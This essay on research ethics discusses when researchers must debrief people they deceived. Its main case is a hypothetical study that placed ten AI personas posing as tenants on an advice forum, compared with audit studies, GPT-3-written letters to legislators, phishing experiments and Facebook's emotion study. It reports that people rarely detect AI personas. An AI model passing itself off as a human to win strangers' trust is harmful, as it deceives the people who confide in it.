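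Debriefing can also reduce trust among members. After learning that ten regulars were programs, they may suspect everybody, and an advice forum depends on strangers believing one another. In a laboratory comparison by Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson (*Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research*, 2013), misleading instructions and false feedback did not damage participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter did. This is only mildly reassuring, because forum members who never agreed to take part may well regard planting ten programs among them as unprofessional.

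Some loss of trust would be justified, since the forum did contain AI personas and could contain more. If members keep their trust only because the team stays quiet, the team is getting the free rider's benefit that Bok describes. The team can also limit the damage by stating exactly which accounts it ran and that it ran no others, which a journalist or an angry moderator can't do. This clears any real member suspected of being one of the team's personas.

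Finally, disclosure can spoil later research. Members who know about the study will watch for AI personas, and so will anyone they tell, so the team could not repeat it there. This is a reason to wait until the data are in. The American Psychological Association's code, which *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* quotes, asks researchers to explain a deception no later than the end of data collection. If researchers never told members, the forum would stay usable for research because its members would remain easy to deceive, which would also leave them more vulnerable to fraud.

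### Whether debriefing can stand in for consent

University guidance sometimes treats debriefing as a late form of consent. Radford says debriefing repairs the breach of informed consent, and Northern Illinois University says an offer to withdraw data "compensates" for the consent researchers did not obtain beforehand. The idea dates back to at least 1983, when Benjamin Freedman published an article titled *Withdrawing Data as a Substitute for Consent*.

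Um and Clarke both reject the substitution. Um points out that once the study is over, members can understand it, forgive it or put up with it, but they can no longer decline to take part. Clarke grants that people who resent the deception may get some satisfaction from withholding their data, but argues that if they would have refused to take part, the researchers have violated their autonomy whatever happens next. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* adds that some people would object to the deception itself, however harmless the study, and that researchers who conceal it also take away their choice about whether to be deceived.

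Humphreys (2015), in *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation*, clarifies the disagreement by dividing autonomy into parts. *Participation autonomy* is control over whether to be in the study. *Behaviour autonomy* is control over one's own actions, which people lose if they act differently because researchers withheld information. *Product autonomy* is control over what researchers make from one's contribution. Asking for consent afterwards can restore product autonomy, but it comes too late for the other two, because the tenant has already had the conversation and perhaps written to the landlord.

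How much choice a debriefing gives back to people depends on what it lets them do. Seattle University's *Incomplete Disclosure and Deception in Research* distinguishes between explaining a deception, letting people withdraw their data, and actively asking their permission to use it. Researchers can also ask people whether they would have agreed to take part had they known about the deception.

| What the team sends | What it does with the data of members who don't answer | What members gain |
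|---|---|---|
| A notice that the study took place | Keeps them | The truth |
| A notice with an offer to withdraw | Keeps them | The truth, and control over their data if they act |
| A request for permission to keep the data | Deletes them | The truth, and control over their data even if they do nothing |
| A question about whether they would have agreed | Depends on which of the above comes with it | A chance to approve or object, on the record |

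How a team treats people who don't answer can greatly affect how much data it keeps. Suppose that 90 of the 400 members answer the team's message, and 60 of them agree to let it keep their data while 30 refuse. The team keeps the data of 370 people if it offers withdrawal, but only 60 if it asks permission. A team that offers withdrawal should not describe the 310 who didn't answer as having consented, since many of them may never have opened the message.

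Withdrawal can also distort a detection study's results, because the people who feel foolish have the most reason to withdraw. In the forum survey, 120 of the 400 members correctly called a persona an AI. Suppose 60 of the 280 who missed the persona withdraw, and nobody else does. The hit rate rises from 30% to 120 out of 340, or 35%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 25%, d′ doubles from 0.15 to about 0.30, and the members appear better at detection than they were. The team should still offer withdrawal and report how many people withdrew.

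Participants' approval after the fact is only limited evidence that a study was acceptable. Humphreys gives the example of a surprise party, which takes away a friend's choice and may still delight her. But the hosts arrange the party for her benefit, while researchers run a study for their own purposes. Um adds that people who forgive researchers for deceiving them are being generous, which does not mean that the study was acceptable. It is still worth asking participants whether they approve, because their answers can help a board decide about the next study.

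Clarke allows that consent after the fact comes close to genuine consent when researchers only observed people, because the main way to wrong them is then to use information about them without permission. This applies to the forum study's baseline, which counts accusations between ordinary members, many of them in exchanges the team had no part in. Permission to keep that material would meet most of the team's obligations to the people who wrote it, but similar permission from the 400 people who talked to a persona would meet much less of what the team owes them.

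### What the public and scholars accept

Surveys about other kinds of experiment give some idea of how many people would object to a study like this. Desposato (2018), in *Subjects and Scholars' Views on the Ethics of Political Science Field Experiments*, described two hypothetical field experiments to members of the public and to scholars, randomly varying the details. Both groups reacted badly to deception and the lack of consent, especially when it was unclear whether the research served a good end. In some cases, half of the respondents said they would rather not be in a typical field experiment without their consent.

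In *Using Citizen Voice to Evaluate Experiments on Politicians*, by contrast, British citizens strongly approved of experiments on Members of Parliament, and their support was no different when researchers deceived the MPs about their own identity or when the design included a debriefing. This may mean that people care less about debriefing than ethicists do, but it more probably reflects who the subjects were. Citizens may think that an MP has a public duty to answer letters properly whoever sends them, a duty that a tenant who comforts a stranger does not have. The citizens were also judging a deception of other people, which is easier to accept than being deceived oneself.

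Attitudes within a group vary too. Fisher and Fyrberg, cited in the 2012 web trial, found that about 70% of student participants took a broadly utilitarian view of such infringements. About 30% might take offence, and a much smaller share would take deep offence. The 30% figure is close to the 32% who objected in the invented survey of a similar forum.

Humphreys discusses how far researchers can infer consent from a survey of people like their subjects, and what to do when some of those surveyed refuse. Researchers could stop if anyone objects, or they could follow a rule of thumb. He mentions a 95% satisfaction rate, which others have proposed for the related problem of how much to tell people when seeking consent. The forum's 68% would fall far short of that. Um would not accept even 95%, because the other 5% have a right to refuse, even for reasons that everyone else finds silly. Asking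 every member in advance would defeat the experiment, so a review board has to work with percentages. Telling people afterwards at least lets those who object say so and withdraw their data.

### Embarrassment at mistaking an AI for a person

Debriefing people after a detection study can make them doubt their own competence, which is an objection that most other deceptions don't raise. In the forum study, a member would learn that they took a program for a neighbour. By contrast, in a study of whether people help a stranger who drops some papers, learning that the stranger was an actor implies nothing about anyone's competence. *Unringing the bell*, an article on false-memory experiments, notes that people may feel foolish or betrayed when they learn of a deception, and that this can damage their trust in science. The team might think it kinder not to tell the 280 people, to protect their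 self-respect.

The usual reply is that nearly everyone makes the same mistake. The enrolled participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats called AI teammates AI hardly more often than they called human ones AI. The forum's figures would support the reply even for the 120 members who got the persona right. Suppose that members either knew or guessed, and that those who guessed said "AI" a quarter of the time, as they did about real people. The share who knew is then

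(0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.067

or about 27 of the 400. Since the data are also compatible with pure guessing, even that may be too many. The team can honestly tell everyone that hardly any members could tell the personas from people. It should be wary of congratulating the 120, most of whom probably guessed and might trust their judgement more the next time.

A member who learns that she can't recognise an AI persona has good reason to check advice about rent against an official source, whoever appears to have posted it. She is unlikely to learn this without a debriefing.

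Clarke is less sure that people always gain from learning about themselves. Learning something that erodes their confidence can leave them less able to run their own lives. A tenant who decides she is a poor judge of everyone online may stop asking for help when she needs it. The risk seems real but manageable, because the finding has more to do with how well current AI systems write than with her judgment, and the team's figures support this.

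Telling a member that 279 others also missed the persona helps much less if she told "Bob" about her panic attacks, because her embarrassment comes from what she disclosed. The team can write to her privately, publish no results for individual accounts and delete her messages if she asks, but it can't change the fact that she confided in an AI agent she thought was a person. Instructing personas beforehand not to invite confidences protects members better, and a study that could not work without such confidences probably should not go ahead.

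A team that stays silent to spare people embarrassment also avoids their complaints. The team may sincerely believe that it is being kind, but Bok's warning about how easily liars find good reasons applies here. The members can judge better than the team whether they would want to know, and the team could have asked people on the similar forum that question when it asked them about the study.

### When a team may stay silent

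The burden of proof should fall on the team that wants to stay silent. It chose the deception, it has all the facts, and it gains from not having to explain itself. Above all, the members can't argue for disclosure, because they don't know there is anything to disclose. *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* describes the American and British psychological associations' position on deception as "no, unless", and the presumption against silence afterwards should be at least as strong. The American association's 1982 principle on debriefing, which Athabasca University reproduces, let investigators withhold information for scientific or humane reasons, but gave those who did so a special responsibility to monitor the research and make sure that withholding it harmed nobody.

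A team can't shed this burden just by having someone else post the comments. Humphreys considers arrangements where a partner, such as a charity or government, takes responsibility for an intervention and the researchers are responsible only for the measurement. He thinks this can be legitimate if the partner is independent and has the standing to act, but that it becomes a way of avoiding responsibility if the researchers design the intervention as consultants and return later to collect the data. A forum owner who was already running AI personas might count as an independent partner, but an owner who switched on ten personas that the university built would not.

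Sommers and Miller would let researchers omit debriefing only if they have no practicable way to do it, their deception is innocuous, *and* any reasonable person would be willing to take part. They thought this test was stricter than current practice. Wanting to protect future studies or fearing that debriefing will upset people is not enough to meet it, and a deception that would badly upset people when they learned of it is hard to call innocuous.

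All three conditions should apply, even though a team can't have a duty to reach people it truly can't reach, because the team chose the design that put them out of reach. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* notes that participants in online studies can drop out before any debriefing, and it cites a recommendation to avoid deception on the web "at all costs" for that reason. The other two conditions stop a team from deceiving people about something serious and then using their absence as an excuse for not telling them. Where debriefing is practicable, a team can easily admit to a trivial deception that nobody would mind.

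A few studies with AI personas could justify not telling people afterwards. Suppose that a persona asks in an anonymous public chat which day the library closes early, thanks whoever answers and leaves. The chat keeps no usernames, the persona tells no story about its life, and the team records only whether anyone called it a bot. Nobody could trace the people who answered, and it is hard to imagine them having a reasonable complaint. Um would still say that the team should not assume their consent, but not telling them would leave very few false beliefs uncorrected.

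The forum study fails every part of the test. The team can message each of the 400 members who replied to a persona. It can't identify all of the roughly 5,000 bystanders, so debriefing them individually is impracticable, but it can ask the moderators to post a notice where the bystanders will see it. The deception is not innocuous, because it includes invented disputes with landlords on a forum where people ask how to keep their homes. And 64 of 200 similar people object to the plan, so to pass the test the team would have to call all 64 unreasonable.

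The team's survey is another reason to debrief people, because 100 of them answer that a real neighbour is an AI. If the team leaves without debriefing them, those 100 may go on believing it, and the neighbours will never learn why some people have stopped replying to them. The team may reasonably send individual scores only to members who ask, because nobody needs their score to correct a false belief about the personas.

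## Studies using fictitious applicants, constituents and phishing emails

By Sommers and Miller's test, most covert field experiments should end with a debriefing. But *audit studies*, which social scientists have run for decades, often end without one. In these studies, researchers send fictitious applications or requests to real decision-makers, vary one detail at random, and compare the responses. A team that doesn't want to tell a forum about its AI personas can cite audit studies as a precedent, so it matters why audit researchers don't debrief and whether their reasons apply to tenants.

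### Why researchers seldom tell employers

The best-known audit study is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, half with names common among white Americans and half with names common among Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, they explain the gap, rather than other differences between the résumés.

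The researchers could not have asked employers for consent, because employers who knew about the test in advance would have treated all applicants alike. But telling them afterwards would not have changed the callbacks, so a decision not to debrief them needs a different justification.

One argument against debriefing employers is that the study takes very little of their time. Somebody reads a few résumés and perhaps leaves a phone message. A debriefing letter might take as long to read as a résumé did, and the employer would learn only that a few of many applicants did not exist.

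Another argument is that the public benefits when researchers expose discrimination. A rejected applicant rarely finds out how an employer treated the others, so people can be treated unfairly without noticing it, even when the pattern is obvious across 5,000 résumés. Employers who discriminate have no good claim to keep it hidden. But this argument justifies deceiving employers better than it justifies not telling them afterward, because researchers can publish the result whether or not they also write to the employers.

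Debriefing could also hurt individual employees. Bertrand and Mullainathan usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two with each kind of name. If they had then sent the firm a letter listing all four, a manager could have looked up who screened them and found that this person called back only "Emily" and "Greg". That can easily happen by chance with four résumés, but the manager might punish the employee anyway. A letter that left out the names would mostly avoid this.

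The strongest reason against debriefing is that it would make later audits harder, just as announcing restaurant inspections in advance would make them less effective. Employers who know about fictitious applicants can look out for them, and those with the most to hide would probably look hardest.

### Telling 6,300 professors

Katherine Milkman, Modupe Akinola and Dolly Chugh ran an audit of university professors and debriefed them afterwards by email. Milkman and Akinola signed the email, and one recipient, the statistician Andrew Gelman, posted it on his blog with his reply (Gelman 2010, *$63,000 worth of abusive research*). According to the email, a fictional student had written to 6,300 professors, one per doctoral programme, at 260 American universities. The student, whose name signalled a race and a gender, asked for a ten-minute meeting either that day or a week later. In their published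 results, the three researchers reported that professors accepted white men 26% more often than women and minorities for meetings a week away, but that the difference almost disappeared for same-day meetings.

Milkman and Akinola debriefed the professors soon after the student's request. They explained both comparisons, repeated the original message so that recipients could recognise it, apologised for any inconvenience, and gave phone numbers for the two review boards that had approved the study. A professor who had turned down a student with a Black or Hispanic name might now feel accused, so the researchers pointed out that people decline meetings for many reasons and that no single reply means anything. They also said they had already deleted the identifiable replies. This protected the professors but left them nothing to withdraw, and one of Gelman's readers, who worked in psychology,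 thought the researchers should have offered withdrawal.

Gelman asked for $10 per professor, or $63,000 in total. He objected that nobody had asked whether he wanted to take part, though he had no objection to deception in psychology experiments. One reader estimated a lower amount, about 79 cents per professor or roughly $5,000 in total, assuming that each spent a minute on the email and that their average salary was $75,000.

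An anonymous junior professor had felt flattered that a student sought them out, and compared the debriefing to finding out that an invitation to a date had been a joke. The lost minutes were not what bothered this professor. Another reader, who had not been in the study, expected to be more sceptical of genuine students in future. Others defended the researchers, arguing that professors would never admit to bias if asked, and one would rather have had the results than the $10. A few dozen readers of a critic's blog can't represent 6,300 professors, but they described harms that the 79-cent figure leaves out.

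The junior professor's case can be used to argue against debriefing. Without the debriefing, they would have thought that a keen student had lost interest, which is a small and common disappointment. But the debriefing also let them complain to their own university's review board, which replied that the researchers should have asked its permission before studying its staff. Whether or not the board was right, it could not have objected if the professor had never been told about the study.

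### AI-written letters to legislators

The closest precedent for a detection study is an experiment by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, described in their Brookings article *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They wanted to know whether AI could flood legislators with convincing letters from fictitious constituents. In 2020, they had undergraduates write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and used it to write more. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, roughly five each, randomly mixing student-written and AI-written letters.

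Kreps and Kriner reasoned that a busy office would not answer a clearly robotic letter, so a lower reply rate for the AI letters would suggest that legislators had noticed something. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI letters, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). The rates were almost identical for guns and health care. The AI letters had a slightly higher reply rate on education, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their reply rate was about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

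Students wrote half of the letters and the AI wrote half, so legislators sent about 2,800 replies to the students' letters and about 2,500 to the AI's, or 89% as many. If the letters were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall gap in reply rates is roughly 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, so the gap is probably real.

Legislators did not necessarily detect the other 11%. An office may ignore a letter because it is vague or doesn't mention the district, without suspecting a machine. It may also answer a letter that seems wrong. One AI letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. A legislator wrote back to ask about the name, agreed with the letter's view on guns and requested a meeting. This counts as a success for the AI in the reply rates, even though the legislator had noticed the telltale error.

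Unlike the survey planned for the tenants' forum, measuring reply rates doesn't require asking members which of their neighbours might be bots, so it doesn't spread suspicion. The forum team could have students write half of the personas' comments and compare their reply rate with that of the AI-written half. But in Kreps and Kriner's study, legislators who answered the human-written letters were also writing to constituents who didn't exist. If the forum team copied this design and told members only about the AI, members would still believe that the personas with student-written comments were real people.

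#### What the legislators learned

Gothamist reports that Kreps and Kriner's plan went through an extra university review because it involved deception. Accounts of the debriefing differ. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, by a former congressman who was then the researchers' colleague at Cornell, says that every legislator received an explanation of the study's purpose and the reason for the deception. Gothamist says that the researchers contacted "some" legislators afterwards to reveal the study and hear their views. The researchers probably wrote to everyone and then corresponded with a few, which would fit the follow-up exchanges they mention.

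Daniel Linville, who chaired the technology committee of West Virginia's House of Delegates, complained that fake constituents had taken time from a legislature with few staff, and that the professors would not answer his questions. His complaint appears in an opinion piece by Erickson, who believes that many legislators never learned of the study. Erickson also writes, incorrectly, that AI generated all the letters, so the piece is poor evidence about who was debriefed. But if Linville's complaint is accurate, his debriefing was incomplete, because debriefing includes answering questions.

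The debriefing also improved the research. Several legislators replied with their reasons for doubting some of the letters. Some ignored anyone who did not identify themselves as a local constituent, and others knew their district well enough to be wary of an unfamiliar name. One, from a less affluent district, said his constituents "write like they talk", so he had taken the more formal letters for spam or mail from outside the district. In hindsight, the legislators may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were, but reply rates alone could not have revealed these reasons. A forum team that does not debrief participants loses this kind of evidence.

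Legislators also had a practical reason to want to know which emails were fake. The article in The New Republic was by someone who, in Congress, had received a tally of constituents' letters and calls before votes. Five emails with mixed politics would rarely change such a tally much, but they might in a small district, and an office can't remove them until someone tells it they were fake.

Even people who knew the study well could mix up who wrote which letter. Kreps and Kriner print the openings of two letters against gun control, one by a student and one by GPT-3. The New Republic prints the same two openings with the authors swapped. Kreps and Kriner's version is more likely to be right. Anyone telling participants which messages were AI-written should copy the labels from the study's records.

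### Phishing experiments

Phishing researchers, like detection researchers, measure whether people recognise a fake. For *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested Indiana University students aged 18 to 24 in April 2005. They collected lists of friends from public social network pages, then sent each student an email that appeared to come from a friend. One example, reported by the Indiana Daily Student (2005), had the subject line "This is cool!" and a link. The link led to a page outside the university's web domain that asked for a university username and password. The researchers checked each password against the university's login system without storing it.

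A control group received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address, and 15 of 94 students (16%) entered a valid password. Among those who thought a friend had written, 349 of 487 (72%) did. After logging in, students saw a false notice that the server was overloaded, and some came back and tried again more than 80 times.

The review board waived consent, and the team afterwards emailed a debriefing to the 921 people who had received a phishing email and the 810 whose names the researchers had used as senders. The supposed senders had good reason to want an explanation, because friends had asked some of them about the strange emails and they had concluded that their computers had a virus. Some may have changed their passwords unnecessarily near the end of the semester. An AI persona would cause the same problem if it imitated a real forum member instead of using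 an invented name.

Of these 1,731 people, 30 (1.7%) complained to the campus support centre and seven (0.4%) asked to leave the study. The debriefing also invited people to comment anonymously on a blog, which received 440 posts in three days, most of them supportive. The critics were furious, and some wanted the university to expel or fire the researchers. Filippo Menczer, whose course the study was part of, told the Indiana Daily Student that "there was no other way to conduct the study". Outsiders who had read about it on a technology website posted abuse aimed at the students who complained, and the researchers closed the blog.

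No one who posted admitted to having fallen for the email, although at least 364 students had. Many wrote that they never would, and that they were speaking for friends. *Social Phishing* attributes this to denial, and people who won't admit to having been fooled may not complain either, so the low complaint rate is only weak evidence of approval. Still, a university told 1,731 people about a fairly aggressive deception and almost none of them complained, which is some evidence that disclosure doesn't have to end in disaster.

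The debriefing did not correct every false belief, and it may have prompted a new one. Many students were convinced the researchers had broken into their email accounts, because they did not know how easy it is to forge a sender's address. Others thought the researchers had read their address books.

### Finn and Jakobsson's case for saying nothing

In another Indiana experiment, the researchers did not debrief the targets. Markus Jakobsson, who had advised the students behind *Social Phishing*, and Jacob Ratkiewicz sent eBay users emails that looked like questions from other users, such as how soon a seller would ship after payment. The link went to the real eBay site, and the researchers learned only that someone had logged in. Up to 14% of targets fell for a single attack. *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006) reports that the university's review board approved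 the study without a debriefing because it judged that debriefing was the only part that could do harm. Targets might feel embarrassed or wrongly conclude that the researchers had taken sensitive information.

Peter Finn and Jakobsson defended this approach in a 2007 paper on phishing experiments. The central passage, which the blogger kc (2009), in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?*, quotes at length, runs roughly as follows:

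- If researchers keep any personal information secure, a phishing experiment should not harm its targets' welfare.
- Federal rules do not treat deception or a consent waiver as violating a personal right, and nobody has a recognised absolute right to know the truth.
- The rules ask for information afterwards only when appropriate.
- In a phishing study carried out in ordinary life, the debriefing may itself harm people's welfare.
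- That possible harm is part of the justification for leaving it out.

kc objects that the argument defeats itself. People would be upset to learn that researchers had deceived them, and the proposed remedy is to deceive them completely. The blogger also doubts that researchers need so much secrecy. People who know they are in a study may behave differently for an hour, but perhaps not for a year, and a cautious estimate of how many people fall for phishing could still guide policy.

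The eBay study strongly supports Finn and Jakobsson's argument. A seller who never hears of the study is left, at worst, with the false belief that a buyer once asked about shipping. The university publicised the research, but the messages were so ordinary that no seller could be sure of having received one. On a forum, by contrast, anyone who read a paper about ten personas could try to identify them by looking for accounts that stopped posting on the same day.

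Even for the eBay study, the argument against debriefing is weaker than it looks, because it includes the harm of embarrassing people but leaves out what they could learn. Someone who logs in through a link in a suspicious email is at risk of doing so again and giving their password to a real phisher. The fear of stolen information is a more serious harm, given what the Indiana students believed, but the researchers could have begun a debriefing by explaining that they had never received any passwords.

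In *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz set themselves the standard that participants or their representatives must be able to verify that the experiment exposed them to no risk. This standard is hard to reconcile with never telling participants about the experiment, because only their representatives could then verify anything. Perhaps a review board can do this when the only question is whether software stored a password, but it can't check what 400 tenants did after reading a persona's comments.

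Security consultants told kc that companies often test their own staff in the same way without telling them. But Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) note that a backlash over deceptive emails has halted earlier phishing simulations in the European Union.

### Which reasons apply to AI personas on a forum

The studies differ from the tenants' forum mainly in whom they deceived and what those people would go on believing.

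| Study | Role of the people in it | What it took from them | What they would believe if nobody told them | Could it expose wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Employers | Time to read a few résumés | Some invented people wanted a job | Yes |
| Milkman and colleagues | Professors | An email and perhaps a diary slot | A student took an interest in them | Yes |
| Kreps and Kriner | Elected officials | About five emails to read | Certain constituents held certain views | No |
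| Jagatic and colleagues | Students using their own email | A click and a login | A friend had sent a link that didn't work | No |
| Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz | eBay users | A click and a login | Another user had a question | No |
| Tenants' forum | People seeking or giving help | Up to six weeks of conversation | "Bob" is a tenant whose landlord backed down | No |

The forum study doesn't take much time from each person either. If each of the 400 members who reply spends ten minutes on the personas, and each of the 5,000 bystanders spends five minutes reading them, the study takes about 67 hours from the first group and 417 from the second. The audit researchers argued, however, that a debriefing might take as much of an employer's time as the study had, whereas a member who has spent ten minutes talking to "Bob" can read a short explanation in one minute.

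The argument from exposing wrongdoing does not apply to the forum's members, because mistaking a well-written program for a neighbour is not misconduct. Most of the argument for protecting later audits fails too. Unannounced inspections are fair to people who have a duty and might hide that they are breaking it, and a tenant who chats about deposits has no such duty. A forum's owner might have one. If the owner advertises that the site removes bots, a team could reasonably test that promise without warning the owner and then publish an embarrassing result. The team would still owe the members an explanation, because the owner made the promise to them.

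Professors and legislators answer strangers as part of their work, which makes it easier to justify taking a little of their time. They can still be hurt, as the junior professor was after a single flattering email. Forum members aren't answering as part of a job, and a persona has six weeks to win their trust. In the study of Indiana students, using a friend's name raised the success rate from 16% to 72%, which shows how much trust matters. People also tell a trusted correspondent more and are more willing to act on what they hear. This gives them more reason to want the truth, even though Finn and Jakobsson might reply that a closer relationship makes the truth more painful and so strengthens the case for silence.

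Members face no close equivalent of the risk to named employees. The team can write to each member privately, as Milkman and Akinola did with the professors, and no manager needs to see the message. Volunteer moderators might face criticism for missing the personas, but the team can tell members how few people anywhere detect them.

Forum comments also last longer than emails. Employers throw away fictitious résumés and phishing links stop working, but any tenant can still find "Bob's" story about withholding rent through a search engine. If 50 new readers a week open a thread containing a persona's comment, 2,600 more people will have read one within a year of the study's end, nearly half as many as the study reached while the personas were active.

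## Facebook's emotion study and disclosure by publication

Researchers who don't write to their participants usually still publish their results, and may think the paper is enough disclosure. Participants in Facebook's emotion study, for example, could learn of it only from a journal article and the press, more than two years after the experiment.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook's News Feed shows users a selection of their friends' posts. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered this selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English. The experiment tested whether emotions spread through text alone. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock were at Cornell University.

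Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. Each time users in one group loaded their feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden. Facebook hid negative posts from another group in the same way, and hid a similar share of posts at random from two control groups. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages, and direct messages arrived as usual.

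The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the drop was only 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the drop comes to one fewer positive word for every five people. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 percentage points. The researchers argued that on a site this large, even their smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

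The results don't prove that Facebook made anyone sad. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer points out in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment* that people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. Some earlier studies had suggested that friends' happy posts make users envious, in which case hiding those posts would have helped. But the average effect could be small even if a few people felt much worse, and there is no sign that the researchers checked for this.

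### How the study avoided university review

Kramer and colleagues wrote in their paper that the study was consistent with Facebook's data use policy, and that all users agree to this policy, which constituted informed consent. The law professor James Grimmelmann disputed this in The Laboratorium's *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014). The policy did not describe the experiment or its risks, name anyone to contact, or let users decline. Later that year, Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, then both at the University of Maryland Carey School of Law, noted that the version in force in January 2012 did not contain the word "research".

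As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell had promised to apply the rule to all its research on people, whoever paid for it, but its review board decided that this study was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Under federal guidance, a university is "engaged" in research when its staff intervene with subjects, obtain identifiable private information about them or obtain their consent. According to the paper, all three researchers designed the study, but only Kramer ran it and analysed the data. Schroeder (2016) says the university researchers also helped with the analysis, but nobody suggests that they altered the feeds themselves.

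Meyer thinks that Cornell probably applied the guidance correctly, but finds it disingenuous to call the data "pre-existing" when Cornell's researchers had helped design the experiment that produced them. Grimmelmann and Henry reject the reasoning because it would let any university avoid review by having a company carry out the risky part. As a hypothetical example, they describe Facebook hosting the Stanford Prison Experiment at its nearby headquarters. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, calls this way of avoiding review "IRB laundering". Humphreys's standard for partnerships also weighs against Cornell's reasoning, because although Facebook had the standing to change its own feed, the academics had helped design the change they later wrote about.

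Because no university board considered a waiver of informed consent, nobody outside Facebook had to ask before the experiment began whether users should be told about it later.

Verma (2014), editor-in-chief of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, responded to the criticism in July 2014. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Verma also wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, that the rule did not stop the researchers from using the data, and that the editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper. The accompanying correction changed only the researchers' affiliations. Verma did not retract the paper, dispute its findings or accuse anyone of breaking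 the law, and did not say whether participants should be debriefed.

### Whether anyone told the participants

There is no sign that Facebook or the researchers told any participant individually about the experiment. Mary Gray wrote in *When Science, Customer Service, and Human Subjects Research Collide. Now What?* (Culture Digitally, 2014) that Kramer had not told users about it before or after it took place. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler report in *Unexpected expectations* (2019) that many people emailed one of the researchers to ask whether the experiment had affected their own feeds, but they had no way to find out. Kramer apologised in a public Facebook post for the distress the study had caused, as Puschmann and Bozdag note in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014).

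Facebook could probably have identified the participants, because it had used ID numbers to select them and to set how many posts each would lose. If it had kept the rules for doing this, it could have worked out who was in which group. Gray suggested a follow-up email with the results and a link to the happy or sad posts that each person had missed. The link would have been unusually good dehoaxing because it would have shown users exactly what the researchers had hidden. Gray also expected a few hundred thousand people to agree to let Facebook keep their data, though this was a guess that Facebook could have tested by asking them.

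### What Grimmelmann and Meyer say about debriefing

Grimmelmann and Henry asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to make Facebook obtain informed consent for research on its users. They would have allowed the same exceptions as the Common Rule, under the same conditions, such as debriefing. They also cited a survey in which 57% of respondents who knew of the study said they would not have wanted someone they cared about to be in it.

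Meyer thinks a board could have approved the study with less than full consent. Facebook changes its feeds all the time, so the risk was arguably no greater than its users ordinarily faced, and a full explanation in advance would have biased the results. This argument is less persuasive under SACHRP's stricter benchmark, which compares a study's risks with those of the average person's daily life. But Meyer adds that advertisers and charities also try to change people's moods every day, and the average person encounters both. Meyer's argument about users' rights is weaker because it relies on users having accepted a policy that mentions research, and the policy in force at the time didn't mention it.

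Even so, Meyer would not have given the researchers a blanket waiver. Meyer writes that they should have told users something about this particular study beforehand and let them decline, then debriefed participants afterwards instead of leaving them to read about the study in the media and wonder whether they had been in it. Meyer and Grimmelmann disagree about how serious the breach was and whether Cornell had to review the study, but both think researchers who withhold information beforehand should normally provide it afterwards.

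Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, argues more broadly that people are subject to an "A/B illusion". They object when a company randomly gives some users version A and others version B to see which works better, yet they accept it when the company gives everyone A without testing it. Suppose an employer wants to encourage saving by sending staff a letter about what their colleagues save for retirement. Sending the letter to half the staff would show whether it works, and would be no worse for them than sending it to everyone on a hunch.

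Some managers refuse to debrief staff after such tests because they fear outrage, so if the ethics board insists on a debriefing, the experiment doesn't go ahead. A newspaper editor added "unfortunately" to a sentence about this in an article Meyer had co-written. Meyer had it removed because she didn't want to imply that the boards were wrong to insist. She would rather persuade people not to be outraged by low-risk tests, so that managers have less reason to fear debriefing staff.

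The A/B argument gives little support to the experiment on the tenants' forum. Meyer limits it to low-risk tests of a practice on the people that practice affects, and excludes experiments that use a company's customers to answer an unrelated scientific question. A forum owner could use it to defend testing two ways of sorting threads, but the university team can't use it to defend its ten personas, because they aren't a trial version of a service that the forum would otherwise have introduced for everyone.

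### Whether criticism drives experiments out of sight

Meyer and four co-authors, writing in *Nature* on behalf of 27 other ethicists, warned that misjudged criticism would drive social experiments underground. One co-author, the philosopher Alex John London, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) that Facebook had not needed explicit consent, though obtaining it would have been better, and that the company should have sought a review. Grimmelmann also conceded that a strict position might push research from universities into companies, where oversight is weaker.

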